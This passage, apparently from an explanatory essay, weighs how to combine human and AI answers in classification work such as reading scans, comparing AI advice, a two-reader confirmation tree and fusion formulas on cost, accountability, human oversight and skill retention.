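The strongest argument for keeping the answers separate is that people ignore much of the correct advice they get, which a fixed rule doesn't do. However, these experiments compared advice only with the confirmation tree, not with the confusion-matrix formula or the Bayesian joint model. Those two methods use the AI's probabilities, which the tree discards, so they might do better than the tree while needing only one person per case. Unlike the tree, they need past data.

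The cost of using the tree depends on how many people already read each scan. A clinic with one reader per scan would have to pay for 1.2 to 1.5 readers per scan on average. A breast-screening programme that follows the European guidelines already has two radiologists read every mammogram, so the tree would save it work. Showing a reader the AI's advice requires only one person for each scan.

Accountability is clearer, at least on paper, when the AI only advises, because one identifiable person makes each decision and can explain it to a patient or a court. Berger and colleagues note that the European AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses, and they argue that the tree meets this requirement because at least one person has chosen every final answer. This oversight is limited, however, because the second person may overrule the first without hearing their reasons, and neither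 has examined the AI's reasons. The fusion formula can provide even less oversight, because it can return a class that neither the person nor the AI put first, in which case nobody has endorsed the result.

Keeping the answers separate can also help people preserve their own skill. People who always see the AI's answer first may lose the ability to work without it, and Berger and colleagues cite early signs of this among endoscopists and students. Under fusion or the tree, everyone has to solve the case themselves, although they may take less care over an answer that only goes into a formula.

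Advice and discussion are the only options when there is no fixed list of answers, as in writing a report or planning a treatment. The meta-analyses have more encouraging results for this kind of work. Creation tasks had the better average in 2024, and in *AutoAnalysis* teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. The second finding is a correlation across very different experiments, so such divisions of labour are worth testing but have not been shown to cause the improvement.

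For yes/no decisions and other classifications, an organisation can compare fusion and advice on the same cases before choosing between them. It records the person's answer before revealing the AI's, lets the person make the final decision, and later calculates the result of fusing the two original answers. This takes a little extra time on each case, but it would provide a direct comparison that these experiments lack.
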